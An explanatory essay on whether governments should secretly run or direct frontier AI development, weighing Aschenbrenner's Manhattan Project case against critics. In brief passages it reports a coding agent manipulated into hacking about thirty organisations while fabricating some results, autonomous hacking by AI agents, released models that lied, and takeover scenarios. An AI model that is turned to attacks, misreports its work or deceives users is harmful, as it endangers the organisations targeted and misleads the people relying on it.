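# Government and Military Control of Frontier AI Development: The Case of a Secret State Programme

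## What it means for a state to run an AI programme

In a state AI programme, a government sets the aims and pace of an effort to build the most capable AI systems, whoever owns the laboratories. The programme is secret if the government classifies its existence, progress or results. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that, as far as the public knew, no national government was operating a project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual work). That qualification matters because outsiders could not distinguish a well-kept secret programme from the absence of one.

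### Frontier models and what they take to build

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with more or less random weights, have the model predict the next fragment of text across a huge amount of writing, and adjust the weights slightly after each error. Later they give it tasks such as programming and reinforce whatever succeeds. The resulting abilities are stored in the weights, and nobody writes them down as rules.

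Training on this scale takes many thousands of specialised chips, the electricity to run them, researchers who know how to keep a long training run from failing, and algorithms, the methods that determine how much ability a given amount of computing yields. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China hold roughly nine-tenths of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems.

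A state can guard some of these inputs much more easily than others. A data centre is too big to steal, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. A thief who copies that file has the model without paying to train it, though he still needs chips to run it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that weights, unlike the means of making a nuclear bomb, can spread around the world within hours. Algorithms may be harder still to contain, because researchers who change jobs still know them.

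### The years before AI surpasses people

The pre-superhuman period is the years when AI already has strategic value but does not yet exceed humans in all areas, so human institutions still decide what to build. An espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 illustrates this period. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. They also had to check its output by hand, because it invented some of its results.

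One reason control settled in these years may outlast them is that the chance to take control may pass. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development: chips spread to more owners, better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, or somebody irreversibly releases such a model. Barnett thinks officials may be unable to tell when they are about to pass the point of no return, so he recommends acting early.

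The other answer is almost the reverse, that a state which does take control may never have to give it up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, considers a government project that reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. If the project could control this AI, which Barnett and Scher would call miraculous, the state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological, military or economic lead large enough to shut down every rival project. One outcome they fear is a stable, global authoritarian regime. They acknowledge that this rests on a chain of uncertain steps, but the possibility explains why a debate over who runs a laboratory in 2026 can become one about the very long-term future.

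### Ownership, direction and secrecy

The phrase "government control" conflates ownership, direction and secrecy. Ownership concerns who owns the buildings, chips and weights. Direction concerns who decides what to build, how fast, and who may use it. Secrecy here means that the state forbids people to disclose what they know and can punish them if they do. Any of the three can occur without the others, and there are historical examples of every combination.

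| Owner | Who sets the aims | State secrecy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | State | Yes | The Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory at Los Alamos |
| State | State | No | Britain's AI Security Institute, when it publishes its tests of AI models |
| State | Researchers | Yes | A state-university professor's cipher device, under a US secrecy order in 1978 |
| State | Researchers | No | A public university's computer science department |
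| Company | State | Yes | Lockheed building the F-117 stealth aircraft in the early 1980s |
| Company | State | No | A shipyard building an aircraft carrier under a published contract |
| Private | Private | Yes | Private inventors' voice scrambler, under a US secrecy order in 1978 |
| Private | Private | No | Meta publishing the weights of its Llama models |

(The two secrecy orders look odd but are the purest cases of secrecy on its own. The government had not asked for either device. It simply forbade the inventors to disclose them.)

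Many real institutions fit more than one row. For example, Sandia National Laboratories works for the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, but a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell manages and operates it, according to the acknowledgements of *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by a Sandia employee. Sandia's staff work for a company on a mission set by the state.

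A state can also direct an AI programme to varying degrees. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented and noted that it covered even foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody late that day, Fortune (2026) reported. The government had decided who could use the models, although it owned no part of them and had not told Anthropic what to train. For a company that sells access, deciding who gets it is a large part of running the business. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's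 *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

State secrecy can also reach private models. Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, directed agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that the administration still had not released its framework for such models, so outsiders were unsure which ones it covered.

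A secret state programme needs state direction and secrecy, but not state ownership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of a government project, describes such an arrangement in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Even if the researchers never became government employees, the venture would be "functionally a project of the national security state". An observer who watched only for a law nationalising OpenAI could therefore miss such a programme.

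### State-like actors

A state-like actor is a body with a state's powers of compulsion, secrecy and force. It can compel people to hand over property or answer questions, make disclosure a crime, and use police and soldiers against anyone who refuses to comply. It is usually a national government, but an alliance that pooled these powers would also qualify, as did the English East India Company once it had its own army and territory.

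A modern AI company has none of this. According to Bostrom, such a company can decide which products to develop, whom to sell them to, at what price and on what conditions. Its home government can block any of those products, require measures against spies, help or hinder its competitors and, as a last resort, commandeer the company. A company can dismiss and sue an employee who leaks, but only a public prosecutor can send the employee to prison. The company also cannot stop a rival from training a more dangerous model.

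States may also be able to outspend companies in the long run. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that governments which become serious about superhuman AI "are likely to out-resource any private company".

### How classification works

Classification is a legal restriction on who may know something. American officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much they expect its disclosure to damage national security. To read it, a person needs a clearance at that level. The government grants clearances after checking matters such as the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, which is a problem for AI laboratories that employ many foreigners.

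To read a classified file, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a need to know, meaning that their task requires that information. Compartmentalisation applies this principle to a whole project. Managers divide the work into parts and tell each person only about their own part, so that one spy or careless talker can give away little. During the Second World War, intelligence from broken enemy ciphers was marked "Top Secret Ultra", and an officer with a Top Secret clearance could not read it unless he had also been given access to Ultra.

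A state can keep an AI programme secret partly by housing it in secure buildings. The American version is the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or whole building with defences against eavesdropping, where people leave their phones outside and the documents stay inside. Aschenbrenner expects the core researchers of a government project to work in one, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs.

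The US government sets up special access programmes for its most sensitive work. These add rules to the ordinary ones and admit only named individuals. The Defense Department may deny that a programme exists, and it may brief only a handful of committee leaders in Congress about a few of them.

Under these rules, the people in an AI laboratory who assemble the training data might not learn how the model scored on a hacking test, and the people who ran the test might not learn how many chips the next model will use. Very few people would see the whole programme, and a scientist who spotted a danger might have no cleared colleague to ask about it.

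### The Manhattan Project

Nearly everyone who writes about a state AI programme has in mind the Manhattan Project, the American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build the first atomic bombs. President Roosevelt approved the plan for full-scale work in June 1942, and the Army set up its Manhattan District that August. Leslie Groves, of the Army Corps of Engineers, commanded the project from September. Factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. Private firms and universities did much of the work under contract. The project cost about two billion dollars and at its peak employed nearly 130,000 people, most of whom built or operated the plants. Many of the workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making.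 Only a few leaders in Congress knew the project existed, Bostrom notes, and Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. Soviet spies still infiltrated it. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later. In January 1947 the Army handed everything to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

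### Would states step in?

Bostrom made an influential prediction on this point in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), long before his 2025 paper. He wrote that "governments would likely seek to nationalize any project on their territory" that they believed to be close to a takeoff, his word for the jump from human-level to far superhuman AI. He thought a powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects by theft, bribery or even conquest, and might destroy the ones it could not acquire.

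His claim assumes that the government sees superintelligence coming, a condition people tend to leave out when they repeat the claim. In 2014 he thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard. He expected them to start monitoring once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be near, after which a state could promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress. But he acknowledged that officials might never understand the issue, or might avoid it because cranks had made it disreputable, and he did not rule out a total intelligence failure.

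He also used the Manhattan Project to distinguish the people who build a technology from those who control it. Scientists and engineers built the bomb. The Army controlled them, the government directed the Army, and the government ultimately answered to American voters, who were then about a tenth of the world's adults.

Events so far support part of the forecast. The US government now watches the leading companies, and in June 2026 it intervened within days of deciding that a model was dangerous, though it imposed a licence requirement rather than resorting to seizure. The 2014 passage was a forecast, not a recommendation, and by 2025 Bostrom was urging people to resist nationalisation.

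Writers disagree about what role states should play in frontier AI development. Aschenbrenner argues that only a government-led project can protect the weights from foreign spies and put such a powerful weapon under a lawful chain of command. Bostrom would have companies with shareholders around the world develop AGI under government rules, because a national project excludes non-citizens. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes the Manhattan Project analogy, arguing that governments keep most military technologies secret without controlling the entire industry behind them. Barnett and Scher want states to build the capacity to halt frontier development worldwide, and eventually to use it. They also present the argument that a national project is self-defeating, since an openly declared American race for superintelligence could push China to race too. Some strategists want the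 great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close to a decisive lead.

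## The case for a government-led programme

Aschenbrenner made his case for a government-led programme in the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring from its team working on how to control AI smarter than people, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. *Situational Awareness* made him widely known almost at once, Fortune (2025) reported, and he now runs a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion that invests in AI. He writes that he almost never favours heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he held this view about AI too until he joined a laboratory.

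### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* begins with military power. He expects superintelligence to make the whole existing US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. The dangers he describes include superhuman hacking and swarms of stealthy drones that destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. He therefore classes superintelligence with nuclear weapons rather than with the internet. He expects civilian uses to follow once the danger has passed, much as Boeing built military bombers before using the same technology in the 707 airliner. The rest of the argument depends on this military forecast. If AI strengthens armies only gradually, as computers did, governments can buy it like other equipment and have little reason to run the laboratories.

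Aschenbrenner also claims that private companies cannot keep such a weapon from foreign spies. He thinks a company would probably fail to protect the weights of a leading model if China's intelligence service made them its top priority. In his view, it would need the intelligence agencies to vet its researchers and the state to guard its data centres. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his prediction that year that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, which meant by June 2026 at the latest. In April 2026 a House committee held a hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

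Aschenbrenner says that security is, in some sense, reason enough for a government project. This argument seems incomplete, because government officers could vet a company's staff and guard its buildings while its managers still decided what to train and whom to sell it to. To justify state direction as well as state protection, he also needs to argue that the government should be in command.

Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. The executive would not need the laboratory's employees to cooperate, since AI would by then be doing most of their work. He also distrusts the special arrangements that AI companies have made to restrain their leaders, and concludes that they collapsed the first time anyone tested them. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, but when it dismissed Sam Altman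 in November 2023, he was back within days.

He argues that the American state, by contrast, has courts, a constitution and generals who would refuse an illegal order. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted long-lived institutions over newly designed ones. He points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, yet nobody proposes giving private companies nuclear arsenals to restrain it.

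The last part of the argument concerns speed and safety. Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. Some tests suggest that the next model may be dangerous, and a three-month delay would make it clearer whether it is. Then an intelligence report arrives saying that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Competing companies would struggle to pause, because any that stopped could lose to a rival, and regulators would be too slow. A single project with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. A state could also defend the data centres and make other countries accept limits on their own projects.

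He says he is not confident that a government would handle any of this competently. This doubt matters because the scenario shows only that a state would have the authority to make the decision, not that it would decide well.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States form an alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies. His model is the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research and each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

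### The forecast and what has happened since

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He expects the US government to take charge whether or not anyone thinks it should. He separately recommends that, since a government project is coming anyway, it start early, so that officials have a couple of years to secure the laboratories and build a working merged organisation. Bostrom more or less accepts the forecast but rejects the advice. The advice does depend on the forecast, because if the project were avoidable, the benefits of starting early rather than late would be a poor reason to start it at all.

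He expected the government to move slowly and then suddenly. One of his precedents is March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. Another is the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee and about $6,000 for the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was coming, but Washington did not heed them for months, and the all-out effort began only that December.

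He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration of AI. By 2027 or 2028, the leading laboratories would have merged more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would have moved to a secure site, and Congress would be paying trillions of dollars for chips and power. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

The frightening demonstration came roughly when he expected it. He had named autonomous hacking as one possibility, and in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies on their own, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories then signed a letter asking the industry to slow down. On 4 October President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force",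 according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton had already called AI a national security issue, and he opposed a pause, KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported.

So far this resembles the forecast, but the Force itself does not. It has 120 days to write a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, and is chartered to seek improvements under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that the Force coordinates agencies and will not operate as a research laboratory. AI companies signed an accord at the White House days before the Force was created, but it was voluntary.

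The companies have also kept considerable influence over the state. In May 2026, hours before he was due to sign an order with a 90-day review of new models, Trump called off the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned to object. Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that the order Trump signed on 2 June asks for a review of at most 30 days, which developers may decline.

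Several developers have pledged $2.4 billion worth of computing to the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science, according to Townhall. Congress, by contrast, has not voted trillions for a national computing cluster. The White House has linked the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), finds the comparison unhelpful, partly because today's leading figures are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas those of the Manhattan Project were scientists, soldiers and officials.

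A magazine article of April 2026, reposted on libretechni.ca, was more generous about the forecast. It judged that Aschenbrenner "may have been prescient", citing Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use a Cold War law to make Anthropic hand over its technology. Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project", and a large enough defence contract might fit that description. A stricter test is whether the government sets the aims and pace of frontier training, and by December 2026 there was no public sign that it did.

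A classified effort could escape notice, but the one he described would be hard to hide because it involves merging famous companies and getting trillions of dollars from Congress. He correctly predicted the alarm and the security agencies' growing interest. The takeover has not happened, but the period he predicted for it runs until the end of 2028.

### The US-China Commission's proposal

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) also called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Congress created the USCC in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The programme was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

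The Commission specifically recommended that Congress authorise and fund large multi-year contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. In this recommendation, the Commission did not call for secrecy or say who would control the finished system.

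USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) gave little evidence that China had begun a crash programme to build AGI. It found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, that the United States and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips, and that China's results in AI were mixed. It also described Project 596, the national effort that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and later state research programmes that produced, among other things, a supercomputer that was for a time the world's fastest. These precedents show only that China can mount a crash programme.

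One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a report carried by ThePrint. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's 793 pages for support. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he reported only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending the programme. He also noticed that the Commission gave two incompatible definitions of AGI. One required it to be "as good as or better than" human ability and the other required it to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so a programme could meet the first without meeting the second.

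Commissioner Michael Kuiken offered a better defence in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This argument doesn't require proof that China is racing to build AGI. But it would justify a crash programme in almost any important technology, so the case for one in AGI needs a further reason.

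Later testimony counts against the idea that China was already racing. Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI. He described a broad effort that runs from chips to applications. China's goals could change, so his testimony weakens Helberg's claim more than Kuiken's precautionary argument.

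As of December 2026 Congress had not created the programme, and the Commission had moved on to other priorities. Its top recommendation in November 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The national technology initiative it called for that year centred on quantum technology, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, repeated the AGI definition but treated China's open models and the data its factories collect as the greater concern.

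Sam Altman, whose company such a programme might absorb, has expressed some sympathy for it. At the beginning of March 2026 he took questions on X about a contract OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Altman said he had long felt that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though it did not seem very likely on the current path. Futurism, which quoted the remark, also cited the journalist Casey Newton's view that Altman did not want the government to nationalise AI companies, at least for now. In the same session Altman called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" (Semafor, 2026, *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*). His remark about a government project shows that the idea is respectable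 at the top of the industry, but it includes no argument for the idea.

### Public ownership on democratic grounds

People on the American left have also argued for public ownership, but for different reasons. The national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI is comparable to a weapon of mass destruction and that company bosses should not control it. But his concern is the power those bosses have over everyone else, and it has little to do with China. He is appalled that researchers who put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent keep building the technology. He adds that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they cannot tell real danger from sales talk.

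Some readers thought the column proposed bailing the companies out. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He contrasted this with France in the 1980s, where the state paid heavily for the companies it nationalised. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, a choice between the public and a few rich men governing this technology.

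Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder measure, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth should benefit humanity. Such a fund could give the public a large share of the profits while the existing managers still chose what to train. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company that the US government partly owned, Buntz reports. If he is right, a project under the national security agencies would meet even more distrust.

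Neither proposal needs secrecy, and the democratic argument is partly an argument against it. Citizens cannot judge how their government uses a system if its capabilities are classified, so a secret programme would leave them as uninformed as Ackerman says they are now. He also objects that the industry is embedding itself in what he calls the Security State. He had argued for expropriation earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, after the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

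He wants to use the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to invoke, but that act gives its powers to the president. A seizure under it would therefore hand the laboratories to the executive branch, which includes the agencies he distrusts. Sanders's fund avoids this problem because Congress would create it and it would not need any power to command. The fund is also not a plan for winning a race. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Sanders was among the politicians calling for government action against the risk of losing control of AI.

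### Is a president safer than a chief executive?

In a bracketed remark, Aschenbrenner says the country will need the government to lead "regardless of the Administration". This follows from his Burkean argument, in which he trusts the institutions around a president, whoever holds the office. Dubach quotes him as saying that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years".

He could hardly argue otherwise, given his own timetable. A project that began in 2027 would pass to a new president in January 2029, around the time he expects AI to start improving itself rapidly. Nobody who supports the project today can know who would be in command then, so it would have to be safe even under a bad president.

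But those 200 years may be a poor guide. A general's refusal to obey an illegal order matters because a president cannot use an army without soldiers. Aschenbrenner himself warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced them. By the same reasoning, if AI replaced soldiers and officials, a president would no longer need their consent. Engineers might train the systems to refuse unlawful orders, or Congress might require several people to approve each important use. These safeguards could prove excellent, but they would be new, and the long record of the old institutions is not evidence that they would work.

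Aschenbrenner also compares the worst case of private control with government roughly as it normally works. An AI company in 2026 has nothing like a private nuclear arsenal. The state can block its products, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June, and the company can challenge the state in court. A government project would put the builder and the overseer on the same side. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that this separation of builder and overseer cannot last, because a company with superintelligence might become too powerful for any government to restrain. That is a good reason for the state to act before a company gets that far, but it could do so either by setting limits or by taking over the work.

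Kuiken's version of the argument does not address this choice. When Axios asked him about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks and said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." Most Americans would agree, but comparing two governments does not help anyone choose between the American government and an American company under its laws.

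Secrecy weakens the argument further, because judges and legislators can restrain a programme only if they learn what it is doing. Aschenbrenner recognises this problem. He says the country probably should not withhold information from Congress as it did over the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Senators could then question nominees before they took the job, but they would still need another way to find out what those officials later built and on whose orders they were using it.

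## The case for several private projects

People oppose a government-led programme for two different reasons. Some think AI resembles electricity or computing, which states buy and regulate without running the industry. Others accept that AI could become as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, and so do not want one organisation to have all of it.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology is one that people use throughout the economy, such as electricity or the computer. It also affects warfare, but often indirectly. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity and the military balance, describes how electricity had many direct military uses, such as communications, and also made factories more productive, so that countries could turn out more weapons.

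Maxwell Tabarrok used this comparison against Aschenbrenner in July 2024, in *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*. He accepted that AI would automate all intellectual work and become essential to armies, but pointed out that every tank and missile depends on electricity, and no government ever put the electrical industry into a Manhattan Project. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing, where the state is a customer and often not the largest one. Tabarrok argues that this is because a government can leave most stages of production open and guard only the last few. A country that understands jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the particular engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that governments oversee almost the whole production chain.

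Whether AI fits this pattern depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. Tabarrok thought it took a lot, and he cited Aschenbrenner's own figures. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the problems by itself and 14 to 23 per cent inside Devin, a program that lets a model work as an agent. If most of the military value comes from the software around a model and the army's secret data, an army can use the same model as everybody else and classify only what it adds.

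One reader of *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, who worked at an AI start-up, replied that a few engineers there had built the software surrounding the model in a few months. The reader considered getting the chips and training the model the hard part, and so thought the weights needed guarding like enriched uranium.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order supports the reader's point, because it restricted Anthropic's models themselves rather than a military product that used them. But it fell well short of taking over the company.

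The history of electricity is also less private than Tabarrok suggests. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* recounts that during the First World War the US government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make an ingredient of explosives. Congress later refused to hand them to the car manufacturer Henry Ford, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body, expanded public control of the region's power. The internet, another of Tabarrok's examples, began as a Defense Department project. States have therefore sometimes owned or started general-purpose technologies, but neither case involved merging a whole industry in secret, which is what Tabarrok was arguing against.

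### What officials might do with control

The economic argument comes from Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). R Street is a free-market think tank, and Thierer opposes government shareholdings as well as outright ownership. He argues that nobody knows in advance which companies and methods will succeed, and that competition is how people find out. If officials co-owned the industry, they would have to choose the winners, and companies would put their effort into pleasing officials. The Cato Institute (2026) recalls old headlines saying Yahoo had won the search wars, and asks what would have happened if the government had invested in Yahoo as its champion.

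Thierer also worries about free speech, because whoever controls a model can influence what millions of people read. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* points out that the designers of a state-built model would have to decide which newspapers it should trust, and the answer might change with the president. As evidence that officials would use such power, Thierer cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

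However, two of his other examples involve regulators rather than owners. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened the licences of private broadcasters because he disliked their coverage. The Civil Aeronautics Board shielded private airlines from competition for decades, until the economist Alfred Kahn helped to abolish it. Officials can evidently make an industry serve their purposes without owning any of it. Thierer would avoid this by relying on broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, which give officials less discretion over particular companies. But that leaves little room for rules aimed at frontier models, such as a duty to test them for hacking ability before release. In *Who should own AI?*, a column in Singapore's Straits Times, Khanna (2026) gives the state a larger role, as a referee that also sets up protected environments for testing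 new tools.

### The price of secrecy

Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, object to secrecy in particular. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they compare the Manhattan Project with the Apollo programme. Each cost about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret and had a single purpose, whereas Apollo was public, led by civilians, and produced technology with many uses.

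They think AI will be useful in so many fields that the country that applies it best will gain more than the one that invents it first. They therefore want public education in AI and local offices that help small businesses adopt it, like those that have long advised American farmers. Secrecy would hinder this, since people cannot adopt a tool they are not allowed to see. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, similarly argues that talk of an arms race hides AI's value as a source of economic growth.

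Chessen and Martell also expect secrecy to reduce public trust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They say the public turned against it anyway because of its association with nuclear weapons and a fear of invisible radiation. But the US government opened nuclear power to private companies in the 1950s, well before the public turned against it, so later openness did not remove the suspicion. The example is a good reason not to introduce a technology as a weapon, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm secrecy does by itself.

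They do not want to leave AI to the market, though. Their federal programme, much of which Thierer would presumably dislike, would pay for power stations, safety research, a national data infrastructure and technical approaches that companies neglect.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, takes the dangers of AGI much more seriously. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note. By centralisation they mean merging all the Western projects, or closing all but the leading one, so that only one organisation does pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a model. They treat "Western" as more or less American because they expect no plausible AGI developers outside the US and China.

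They compare different numbers of projects, not different owners, and they expect the US government to work closely with the laboratories in either case. Several companies under strict government rules would still count as several projects. They compare the options on racing, power concentration and information security.

### Racing

Centralisation would probably reduce racing among American laboratories, since a single project would have no domestic competitor. Davidson and Hadshar are unsure how large this benefit would be. Teams within one project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also make AI safer, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in their competitors' models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

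The effect on racing between the United States and China is unclear and depends mainly on the size of the American lead. If the United States is three months ahead and wants to spend six months testing a dangerous model, China could overtake it in that time, so the United States would be strongly tempted to skip the tests. With a lead of twelve months, the United States could finish the tests and still be six months ahead. Going faster early can therefore let a country slow down later, around the time AI passes human level, when Davidson and Hadshar think a pause would be most valuable. This works best if the winner takes nearly everything and if governments act rationally and know how far ahead they are, since a government that wrongly thought it was behind would race anyway.

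Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy might shorten it, and China might speed up in response. The government might also waste a longer lead, because a president who had merged the laboratories to beat China would find it hard to explain why the project had paused.

The obvious reply is that companies are already racing unchecked. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races with no meaningful regulation, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Davidson and Hadshar thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful side of competition among Western projects, but that now looks optimistic, because developers may decline the review of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026.

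A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that more projects would add risk even if nobody raced. Each project that builds AGI might produce a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, and a single such system could be catastrophic if attacking is easier than defending. If five projects each ran an independent 5 per cent risk, their combined risk would be about 23 per cent.

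Davidson replied that more projects also mean more chances of success. One responsible laboratory might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce such clear evidence of danger that the others changed course. He thought this benefit outweighed the drawbacks for the next few years, but that the balance could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. The reader doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and later noted that companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers had used them anyway. Davidson agreed that this counted slightly against his view, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

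That claim is much narrower than a general preference for competition. Merging American companies also would not remove every extra risk, because foreign projects would continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that when several powers compete, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone.

### Power concentration

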